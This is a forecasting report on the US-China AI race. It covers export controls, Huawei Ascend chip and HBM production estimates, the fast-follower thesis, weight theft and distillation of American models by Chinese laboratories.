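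Still, four years of controls have not steadily widened China's lag, which has mostly stayed between four and nine months since mid-2024. Supporters can argue that the lag would have shrunk without the controls, and that leaks supplied a large part of China's chips. Critics can reply that a policy with such large leaks was never going to work as intended. Nobody can observe what would have happened without controls, so 2027 offers a better test. If the rental rule holds, memory stocks run down and China's lag still stays near seven months, the case that compute determines the lead will be much weaker.

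### Forecasts with and without controls

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the clearest forecast of what looser rules would do. It estimates that if China were sold three million H200s in 2026, it would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so the sale would raise the Institute for Progress's figure for China from 4.6 million to 7.6 million. By the two conversions above, that would cut the lag by two to four months.

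By the same method, China would have been roughly two to three months further behind at the end of 2025 without smuggled chips, using Epoch AI's median estimate of how many there were. Losing all access to rented computing power abroad would set it back roughly another two to three months in 2027. These are national averages, and losing that access would set back Moonshot and Alibaba, which depend more on overseas data centres, much more than companies that already use some domestic hardware.

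Anthropic, which competes with the companies it wants Washington to restrict, forecasts a larger effect. It argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped both distillation and the evasion of export controls. In its other scenario, Chinese laboratories catch up and might take the lead, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Distillation Attacks Let China Nearly Match US AI Models*. A 12-month lead is plausible, since the gap in computing power alone implies a lead of about 13 months. A 24-month lead would require that almost nothing leaks and that Chinese researchers have little success in finding their own methods.

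Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap in computing power to widen in the near term, but told VOA that China's switch to domestic chips could leave it less vulnerable later. If he is right, the controls help the United States most if AGI arrives soon. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) forecasts that China will remain "at least a close second" despite limited compute.

### Electricity

China is ahead in electricity, one input to computing power. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, ten times as much as the United States, according to SAN. Much of that was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum, but China's lead is large enough to remain after accounting for this.

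Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, before cooling. At that rate, the 4.6 million H100-equivalents in the Institute for Progress's estimate would need less than 10 gigawatts, under 2 percent of the generating capacity China added in a single year. China can therefore use inefficient chips, but it is still short of chips.

American companies, by contrast, could have chips sitting idle while they wait for electricity. The International Energy Agency expects US data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about 9 percent of the country's electricity. That is an average of 49 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the generating capacity the United States added in 2025.

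A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum thread about Huawei's servers, expected China to be well behind in 2027 but to have "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030. The commenter argued that by then China might have mastered the most advanced chipmaking machines while power shortages slowed the United States. Even if American computing capacity stopped growing and China's grew 2.5-fold a year, China would need about two years to close a sevenfold gap. If American capacity still grew by half each year, China would need almost four years.

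## Forecasting China's own production of AI chips

China will depend on imported, smuggled and rented chips until its own factories can make enough. Most forecasts of Chinese output focus on Huawei, because its Ascend chips make up about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese chip companies produce, by Epoch AI's estimate. Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others make the rest, so the national total is about a quarter higher than Huawei's.

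An AI chip has two main ingredients. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, prints many copies of a processor, called dies, on a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. The share of dies that work is the yield. A packaging plant then joins the working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come from a different factory. A shortage of either ingredient limits output, so

chips = the smaller of (wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip).

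Multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each one gives the computing power produced.

### A worked estimate for 2026

Yield depends heavily on the size of the die. Defects fall at random across the wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²).

Epoch AI illustrates this with an assumed yield of 70 percent for one of Huawei's phone processors, which measures 137 mm². At the same defect density, only 18 percent of the 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, would work, compared with 35 percent of the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 for this reason.

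The example below is for the Ascend 950DT, the version of the new chip with faster memory. The wafer and memory figures come from a SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which projected that SMIC would have 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that Huawei would need at most 20,000. The remaining inputs are Epoch's, including an assumption that 80 percent of chips survive packaging.

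| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 20,000 × 12 | 240,000 |
| Working dies per wafer | 143 × 35 percent | 50 |
| Finished chips per wafer | 50 ÷ 2 dies per chip × 80 percent | 20 |
| **Limit set by processor dies** | 240,000 × 20 | **4.8 million chips** |
| Huawei's share of Chinese HBM | 2 million stacks × 75 percent | 1.5 million stacks |
| **Limit set by memory** | 1.5 million ÷ 4 stacks per chip × 80 percent | **300,000 chips** |
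| Computing power | 300,000 × 0.5 | 150,000 H100-equivalents |

Memory limits chip output more than the supply of dies does. SMIC could supply dies for 16 times as many chips as the memory allows, so output would double if the memory supply doubled, but doubling SMIC's wafers or yield would not raise it. Epoch's more detailed model, which accounts for the months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, gives 240,000 chips.

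Huawei will probably make far more chips than that in 2026, because it has other sources of memory. Epoch's median estimate is 1.5 million:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
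| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Together these chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Epoch bases its figure of less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output on this total. They would add almost a third to the computing power that ChinaTalk estimated China already had. About half of the total would come from chips that need foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year.

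### Memory

CXMT, the largest Chinese maker of ordinary memory chips, is China's best hope for making HBM. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had sent Chinese chip designers samples of HBM3E, the type used in many recent Nvidia chips, and planned limited production by the end of the year. About 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E worked, compared with about 70 percent at the South Korean company SK hynix.

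Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high for 2026. If none of them ship before January, Huawei's output for the year falls to about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

CXMT has ample factory capacity, with three plants that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month and more under construction. But it earned 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory, so it gives up profitable sales with every wafer it moves to HBM. Its prospectus lists no HBM project. The government might still push it to convert more lines, and a packaging plant for HBM in Shanghai is due by the end of the year.

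Huawei partly gets around the shortage by using slower memory in the 950PR. Huawei describes this memory as HBM, but Epoch infers from a purported photograph and the chip's bandwidth that it is closer to the memory in phones. It suits processing a prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic, but it slows the chip when the model generates its answer, because the chip must then fetch the model's parameters repeatedly.

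Huawei is also designing its own HBM and will present a paper on it at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027. World Journal's *華為研發新HBM晶片 標榜性能超越韓廠* reports that the design has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the current HBM4 standard. The design bonds five wafers directly on top of one another, which requires very precise alignment and could make yields low. Huawei would still need a factory that could produce the memory by the million.

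### Lithography and chipmaking tools

The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it uses an older kind and exposes each layer several times, which is slower and creates more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chip. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030 and doubts that China will have its own EUV machines before then.

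Older tools have been easier to obtain. Patel and colleagues point out that Japan and the Netherlands often copy American restrictions six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to order years' worth of equipment. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 and is building its own factories. As a result, processor dies are no longer the main constraint, even though SMIC's yields are poor.

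Huawei's long-term answer to its lack of EUV lithography is LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of circuits to fit more transistors into the same area. A stack works only if both layers work. At the yields in Epoch's illustration, about half of the stacks made from phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1 percent of the stacks made from 800 mm² dies would. Huawei has started with phones. Epoch expects the first stacked Ascend AI chip in 2030, while Nvidia plans to stack denser circuits in 2028.

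### The Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's Rubin

Ahmed compares Huawei's upcoming chip with Nvidia's newest. The table also includes Epoch AI's figures for the connections between chips. A PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second, measured here using four-bit numbers, the least precise format the chips support.

| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin | Rubin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | 2 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS | 17.5× |
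| Memory capacity | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2× |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 19.2–22 TB/s | 4.8–5.5× |
| Link to other chips, each way | 1 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8× |
| Chips in one closely linked system | 8,192 | 72 | n/a |

Huawei's chips are furthest behind Nvidia's in raw arithmetic, which matters most for training. The gap in memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a model can generate text, is less than a third as large. Measured by bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Epoch estimates that Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would be 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028.

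Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips. On paper, a system of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs does as much arithmetic as 468 Rubins, or six and a half of Nvidia's racks. But data travelling between distant chips passes through shared connections that can become congested, and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how much this matters. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch estimates for 2026 would fill only 39 such systems.

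Software widens the gap further. Programmers control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, which the leading AI laboratories have tested for many years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. When a DeepSeek training run on Ascend chips failed in 2025, even Huawei's engineers couldn't fix it. The Council on Foreign Relations cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C delivered 60 percent of an H100's performance, whereas Epoch's conversion from paper specifications gives about 80 percent.

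The software bottleneck could ease faster than the others because it doesn't depend on new factories. DeepSeek is now moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN, and each laboratory that makes this move finds faults that Huawei can fix. Better software can make a large difference. On one Nvidia system, a software change raised text output almost fivefold.

### Competing forecasts of output

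| Forecaster | 2025 | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 chips | – | – |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM | – |
| Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million in 2027 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | About 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM; 12–18 million in 2030 in an optimistic case |
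| Institute for Progress | – | Equivalent to 62,000–160,000 Nvidia B300s | – |

Huawei itself expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Epoch cites.

The forecasts differ mainly because they count different things. Patel and colleagues' 2026 figure leaves out smuggled memory and slower memory. Together with the old stockpile, these account for most of Epoch's total. The Commerce Department's figure covers chips made in China, but many of Huawei's 2025 chips contained dies from TSMC. The Institute for Progress measures computing power in units of a newer Nvidia chip, so its numbers look small next to counts of Huawei's Ascend chips.

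The forecasts also use different comparison groups. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of all Huawei's American competitors, which gives a share of less than 1 percent. The Institute for Progress figures, which the Hudson Institute cites, work out to 0.9 to 2.3 percent of American production. For 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations puts Huawei at under 3 percent of Nvidia in its median case and 4 percent in its high case.

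The forecasts disagree by a factor of five or more about the number of chips, but nearly all of them put Huawei's computing power at 1 to 4 percent of American output. Several of these organisations support export controls, and low Chinese output suggests that the controls work. However, Huawei's own sales target implies a similar share.

For the part of Huawei's output that uses Chinese HBM, Epoch splits the gap with Nvidia into two factors, usable memory and computing power per gigabyte. In its forecast for 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total computing power is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in memory falls to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 times, leaving a gap of about 100 times. Memory accounts for most of the forecast gap for the next year or two, and the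 performance of each chip matters about as much after that.

Huawei's roadmap gives dates and specifications but no quantities. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (2025) listed the Ascend 960 for 2027 and the 970 for 2028. A year later Huawei brought the 960 forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, and added an Ascend 980 for 2029, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Huawei also admitted that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

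A faster chip may not increase the country's total computing power if it also needs more HBM. The first version of the Ascend 960 will have 288 GB of HBM, according to DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var* (2026). That is three times as much as the version of the 950DT that Epoch expects to ship first, but the 960 will be only twice as fast. As long as HBM is scarce, using the same supply for 960s instead of 950DTs would yield a third fewer operations per second.

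The roadmap also gives a rough measure of how far Huawei's individual chips lag behind Nvidia's. Huawei plans for the Ascend 980 to reach 28 PFLOPS in 2029, less than Rubin offers in 2026, though its planned memory bandwidth of 38.4 TB/s would be well above Rubin's.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody outside Huawei knows exactly how many chips it has made, so forecasts can only be checked against later estimates. Epoch's estimate of 800,000 for 2025 is four times the Commerce Department's figure and double the Council on Foreign Relations' median case. It equals the Council's high case, which the Council described as very aggressive. Huawei's own statements fit the higher figures. By September 2026 it had deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C, according to Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026). If each contained the usual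 384 chips, those systems alone used at least 384,000.

The Council also reported that SemiAnalysis expected 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. But Patel and colleagues had forecast 805,000 for that year and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. The Council may have mixed up the years or relied on an older estimate.

Patel and colleagues correctly identified memory as the bottleneck for 2026, and their estimate for chips with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch's. But they also wrote that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends without more foreign HBM. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Ten days after their article appeared, Huawei announced the 950PR, which probably uses such memory and makes up half of Epoch's total. A forecast that assumes a company will keep making the same product can miss a new design that avoids the shortage.

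Patel and colleagues underestimated CXMT's capacity for ordinary memory. They expected it to process 257,000 wafers a month in 2026, and it can now process about 300,000. They also thought it would probably be able to make HBM3E in 2026, but by late November it had produced only samples and early test runs. Huawei has met only part of its schedule. The 950PR was in production in the first quarter of 2026, as planned, but the 950DT had still not arrived in late November.

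In an earlier article on Chinese computing power, Epoch AI predicted that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips for at least the next few years whenever they could get them. Its 2026 study finds that they still do. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Huawei's Eric Xu claimed Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, but he gave no figures, and US and Chinese restrictions limit what Nvidia can sell there.

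### The Metaculus tournament on Chinese chips

Metaculus ran a forecasting tournament on Chinese AI chips to support research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on the risks of advanced AI. According to *Metaculus launches round 2 of the Chinese AI Chips Tournament*, the second round included questions on whether a Chinese company would train a frontier model before 2027 and whether one would place a large order for domestic or American chips.

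The most relevant question is Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024). Forecasters estimated the probability that, if a Chinese company trains a frontier model before 2027, at least one such model will have been trained mainly on Chinese chips. In one saved copy from late 2024, the median of 22 forecasters was 54 percent. In another, the median of 27 forecasters was 71 percent, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 50 to 79 percent. With so few forecasters, five new ones or a few revised forecasts could explain much of the rise.

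Evidence since then has been mixed. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs, and Meituan says it has trained a large model on them. But DeepSeek's run failed, Moonshot depends on computers abroad, and Alibaba and ByteDance appear to rely on Nvidia chips.

The answer will probably depend on what counts as a frontier model. If the test is a fixed amount of training compute, 71 percent looks reasonable, but it looks too high if the model must be close to the best in the world at release. The question closes on 31 December 2026.

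Forecasters were more confident about purchases. In the copy with 22 forecasters, Metaculus also showed a 99 percent chance that a Chinese company would place a large order for domestic chips before 2027, and a 33 percent chance of a large order for American or allied chips. In September 2026, HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) listed a report that DeepSeek had bought 160,000 Huawei AI chips.

That order shows what a single laboratory could do with Chinese hardware. If the chips are Ascend 950s, they amount to about 81,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they could perform as many operations in about six months as training Grok 4 took. They may well run less efficiently than that, given the state of Huawei's software. Grok 4 will also be two years old by 2027.

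### Chip self-sufficiency and the date of AGI

If AGI arrives by about 2029, Chinese factories will probably have made too few chips for China to reach it first. Epoch estimates that Huawei could make 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM. If one laboratory used all of them for a six-month training run at 40 percent of peak speed, the run would reach about 6×10²⁷ FLOP, 12 times as much as Grok 4. If frontier training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest American runs in mid-2028 will use five to ten times as much compute as this Chinese run. China would be 14 to 17 months behind in training compute, even with its whole annual output devoted to one run.

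China could still win such an early race with better methods or with foreign chips that it already has or can rent. Domestic production would add to that supply but is unlikely to decide the outcome.

The forecast is much less certain for the 2030s. If Huawei starts 100 times behind Nvidia in 2028, the time it needs to close the gap is

years to parity = log(100) ÷ log(yearly relative gain),

where the relative gain is Huawei's growth factor divided by Nvidia's. In Epoch's model, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM gains about 1.4-fold a year on Nvidia from 2026 to 2028.

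| Huawei's yearly gain on Nvidia | Gap falls to fivefold | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold, as in Epoch's model for 2026–2028 | About 2037 | About 2041 |
| 2-fold | About 2032 | About 2035 |

The second row is an assumption, but not an extreme one. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, in which China greatly expands its memory factories, Huawei would make 12 to 18 times as much computing power as in the 2028 estimate. That would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

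These dates refer to yearly production. The stock of working chips would take longer to even out, because American companies would still have the chips they bought in earlier years. But China's own chips could matter before it reaches parity. At a fivefold gap, China could train models about as large as American ones if it concentrated its chips in one or two laboratories while American chips were split among many. By then the United States would also have lost most of its power to slow China by restricting exports.

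AGI arriving before 2030 would therefore favour the United States more strongly than AGI arriving in the mid-2030s. The Metaculus median for the first general AI system is November 2030, near the start of the period when Chinese chips could begin to affect the race, so a forecaster should not assume today's chip gap for every possible date.

Several developments would justify moving that period earlier:

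- **CXMT makes HBM3E in volume by mid-2027 with yields above 50 percent.** At 50 percent, the same wafers would supply memory for 1.7 to 2.5 times as many chips as at the present yields of 20 to 30 percent.
- **Independent engineers open a 950DT or 960 and find only Chinese dies and memory.** Their report would matter most if Huawei were already shipping hundreds of thousands of these chips.
- **A Chinese laboratory publishes a detailed account of training a leading model on Ascend chips.** The share of peak speed that it achieved would show how far CANN still trails CUDA.
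- **A Chinese EUV machine enters commercial production, or Huawei ships a stacked Ascend before 2030.** Either would weaken the assumption that Nvidia keeps its lead in performance per chip.

Forecasters should move the period later if CXMT's yields stay below 30 percent through 2027, if Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea close the gaps in their controls on tools and memory, or if Huawei's output falls once its foreign memory runs out. The first sign of a fall could come in early 2027, when Huawei will have to fill its orders largely with Chinese memory.

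## Whether China will stay a fast follower

A fast follower reproduces each advance soon after the leader makes it, at lower cost. The fast-follower thesis is that Chinese laboratories will keep matching American models within months but will not pass them. China could instead fall further behind or take the lead. If the thesis holds until AGI, the United States will reach AGI first and China will follow roughly half a year later.

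Having a leader to copy would explain why China's lag is shorter than its chip supply suggests. The gap in computing power alone would put China about 13 months behind, but the measured lag is about seven. If copying accounts for the difference of around six months, Chinese laboratories will lose that advantage once they draw level.

Several American analysts expect China to remain a fast follower. In May 2025, the security company Recorded Future estimated in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* that Chinese models were three to six months behind. It thought they might do better at times or in some sectors, but were unlikely to gain a lasting lead over American models by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends the group's scenario *AI 2027*, in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028 despite stealing American secrets and finished models. The group concedes that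 China would be in a strong position if AI doesn't start rapidly improving itself until the 2030s.

Helen Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, and two co-authors argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that regulating AI would not cost America its lead. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Toner describes how Chinese companies "fast-follow" American ones, but warns against assuming that their progress comes only from theft.

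Some Chinese executives have warned that imitation could keep China a follower. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the real gap with America was between originality and imitation, and that China would always be a follower unless this changed. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. He said distillation could keep narrowing the gap but made it hard to truly surpass the leader, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

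The same article compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly move faster than the boat but can't overtake it. The comparison works only if Chinese laboratories can't make progress without following American ones.

### What a follower saves

Copying can't eliminate the lag. Epoch AI points out that even if a laboratory knew every detail of an American model on its release day, it would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. This fits the record so far, as the shortest time a Chinese model has taken to match a record-setting American reasoning model is 3.8 months.

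A follower's first advantage is knowing that a result is possible. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Several imitations of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, appeared within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. A follower avoids dead ends, although nobody seems to have estimated how many months this saves. However, Zhipu and MiniMax use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they are doing far more than repeating known methods.

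Published research and open-weight models help both countries. American laboratories can read DeepSeek's papers and download its models, so open publication probably accounts for little of the six months. Open weights matter more inside China. Once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can train on that developer's open model, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

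Researchers who change jobs also take ideas with them. Toner notes that an important secret about how to train a model may fit in a single sentence. AI Futures Project thinks such leaks explain why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. But the movement of researchers does not clearly favour China. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

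It also becomes cheaper to reach a given level of capability as methods improve. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and that amount does not grow, it must wait until the cost has fallen tenfold. The conversion into months is the same as for a gap in computing power, with the yearly fall in cost in place of yearly growth:

| Yearly fall in cost | Wait |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
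| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The last row uses the rate in the title of a forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. A commenter on the post thought a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was reasonable. The commenter thought this range overstated the progress in methods, but that threefold was too low. These falls in cost can include the effects of distillation, so a forecaster who adjusts for distillation separately could count the same saving twice.

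### Theft of model weights

Anyone who stole a model's weights (its trained parameters) would have its full capabilities without needing the research team, the months of work or the money to train it. Toner says the weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes, which makes them difficult but possible to steal.

The incidents she describes involved secrets other than model weights. In 2023, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, a court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who had worked at Google, of economic espionage. Much of what he took concerned Google's AI chips. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories. None of these incidents shows that China has obtained the weights of a leading model, so weight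 theft matters more for forecasts than for explaining today's lag.

If China stole the weights of a leading US model, it could quickly close almost all of the gap in usable capability. The gap would grow again unless China could train a successor. China would also need enough chips to run the stolen model widely. In *AI 2027*, China steals model weights but never fully closes the gap.

### How much distillation matters

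Distillation is the best-documented form of copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms over five months. It attributed some of the suspected activity to Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot. The Business Times reports that OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot.

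Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, telling a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can collect Claude's answers and also improve its own design. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters about an accusation concerning GLM-5.3. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

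For that article, Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that training on American models' answers had spread from universities into mainstream industry. Much of this work is for smaller, cheaper models, so the findings show that the practice is common but not how much it helps China's best laboratories.

Three estimates address that question. The last row is based on the assumptions that Epoch's "several-fold" saving means three- to fivefold and that effective computing power grows 13-fold a year.

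| Source | Estimate | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, cited by 80,000 Hours | Distillation closes about half of a 13-month gap | 6½ months |
| Saif Khan, cited by Hindustan Times | Without it, a gap of three to six months could almost double | Up to 3–6 months |
| Epoch AI | It reduces the computing power needed several-fold, but probably less than tenfold | 5–7½ months |

The evidence behind these estimates is thin, although they look consistent. Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same Chinese model with and without distilled data. Outsiders lack both the model and the data, and the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CNAS. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and other technical skills than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this pattern, but so could a decision to devote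 scarce chips to the most useful skills. CNAS argues that distillation must work, because otherwise its continued use would be "a remarkable strategic error".

The main disagreement is about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. American companies now use more than half their computing power for such techniques, up from 5 percent in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A follower that trains on a finished model's answers gets part of the benefit without using that much computing power. In one study, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

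Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, disputes how much distillation helps. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning that each laboratory must do itself. Chinese laboratories could pay domestic experts to write equally good data, but copying a model is much cheaper. If that is right, blocking distillation would raise China's costs and delay some releases, but would not permanently double its lag.

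Toner thinks distillation helps Chinese companies keep up but is unlikely to be the main reason they do. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a congressional committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent. A reasonable estimate is that it accounts for two to five of the six months that Chinese laboratories save, and that the rest comes from other forms of copying, their own research and better use of their chips.

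ByteDance is a partial test. Zhang acknowledged that giving up distillation was making the company fall behind. If its models remain well behind those of Moonshot and Z.ai through 2027, even though ByteDance has more money, the higher estimates will look more plausible.

### The defences of late 2026

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. The company says its system wrongly flags less than 0.1 percent of legitimate activity, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The measures might cost Anthropic about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, and the company has said they may not remain effective.

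A 90 percent cut to the 180 million messages that Anthropic counted in five months would still leave 18 million, slightly more than the total that alarmed the company in February. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 90 percent cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, and a 99 percent cut with only 1 billion. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on which end of Anthropic's range is right.

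Reuters' sources say the defences are already slowing Chinese laboratories. They have slowed Moonshot as well as contributing to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, and Moonshot has started distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead, according to The Business Times. These accounts come from unnamed people, and the new limits on rented chips, which took effect in the same month, may explain part of the slowdown. Moonshot's change of source suggests that defences will work poorly unless every leading American laboratory adopts them.

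Z.ai still released a new model, GLM-5.4, in late November. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai claims that a new design lets it match models about three to four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, original engineering will have made up for some of the lost data.

The clearest evidence will be how long China takes to match models released shortly before the new defences. Chinese developers have taken 6.5 months on average to match American records. If they have not matched Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, by June 2027, the lag will have nearly doubled, as Khan's estimate implies. Tighter chip controls could also explain the longer lag.

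### Original Chinese research

DeepSeek has produced two widely noted methods that were not copies of finished American products. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory a model needs while it reads and writes text. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) reduces the computation needed for reinforcement learning by scoring each answer against other answers to the same question. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, although many of them work in the United States.

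This work is strong evidence that Chinese laboratories do more than imitate. It is weaker evidence that they will take the lead, because both methods mainly save resources and DeepSeek published them, so American laboratories can use them too. The advances that began new periods of progress, including modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI attributes this partly to computing power, since researchers need a lot of it to test whether an idea still works at large scale.

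### If AI speeds up American research

The lead could grow if American laboratories use their best models to do AI research and keep those models to themselves. Chinese laboratories could not then train their own models on the outputs, and might not know what was possible. American laboratories also have more chips to run AI researchers on, so the capability gap could widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

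In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that AI's contribution to research was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. Chinese laboratories are also trying to use AI in their research. According to CNAS, MiniMax claims that M2.7 was the company's first model to help with its own training. Some researchers at Chinese laboratories suggest that models able to build their own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation will lack.

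AI researchers would probably speed up progress by less than the word "explosion" suggests. Experiments need chips, so adding AI researchers brings diminishing returns. In the AI Futures Project's model, a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold. An American company that kept its best model private would also give up sales that could pay for more chips, and China would have its own AI researchers some months later.

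Even a 25-fold speed-up would make a short lead very important, because six months at that pace would produce as much progress as 12½ years at the old one.

China's lag in months can stay constant while this change happens. Suppose the United States is seven ECI points ahead and both countries gain 14 points a year, so China is six months behind. American progress then doubles to 28 points a year. China could double its own pace six months later, or it could continue at the old pace.

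| | At the start | A year later, if China also speeds up | A year later, if China doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 7 points | 14 points | 21 points |
| Time since the US was at China's level | 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Time China needs to reach the current US level | 6 months | 6 months | 18 months |

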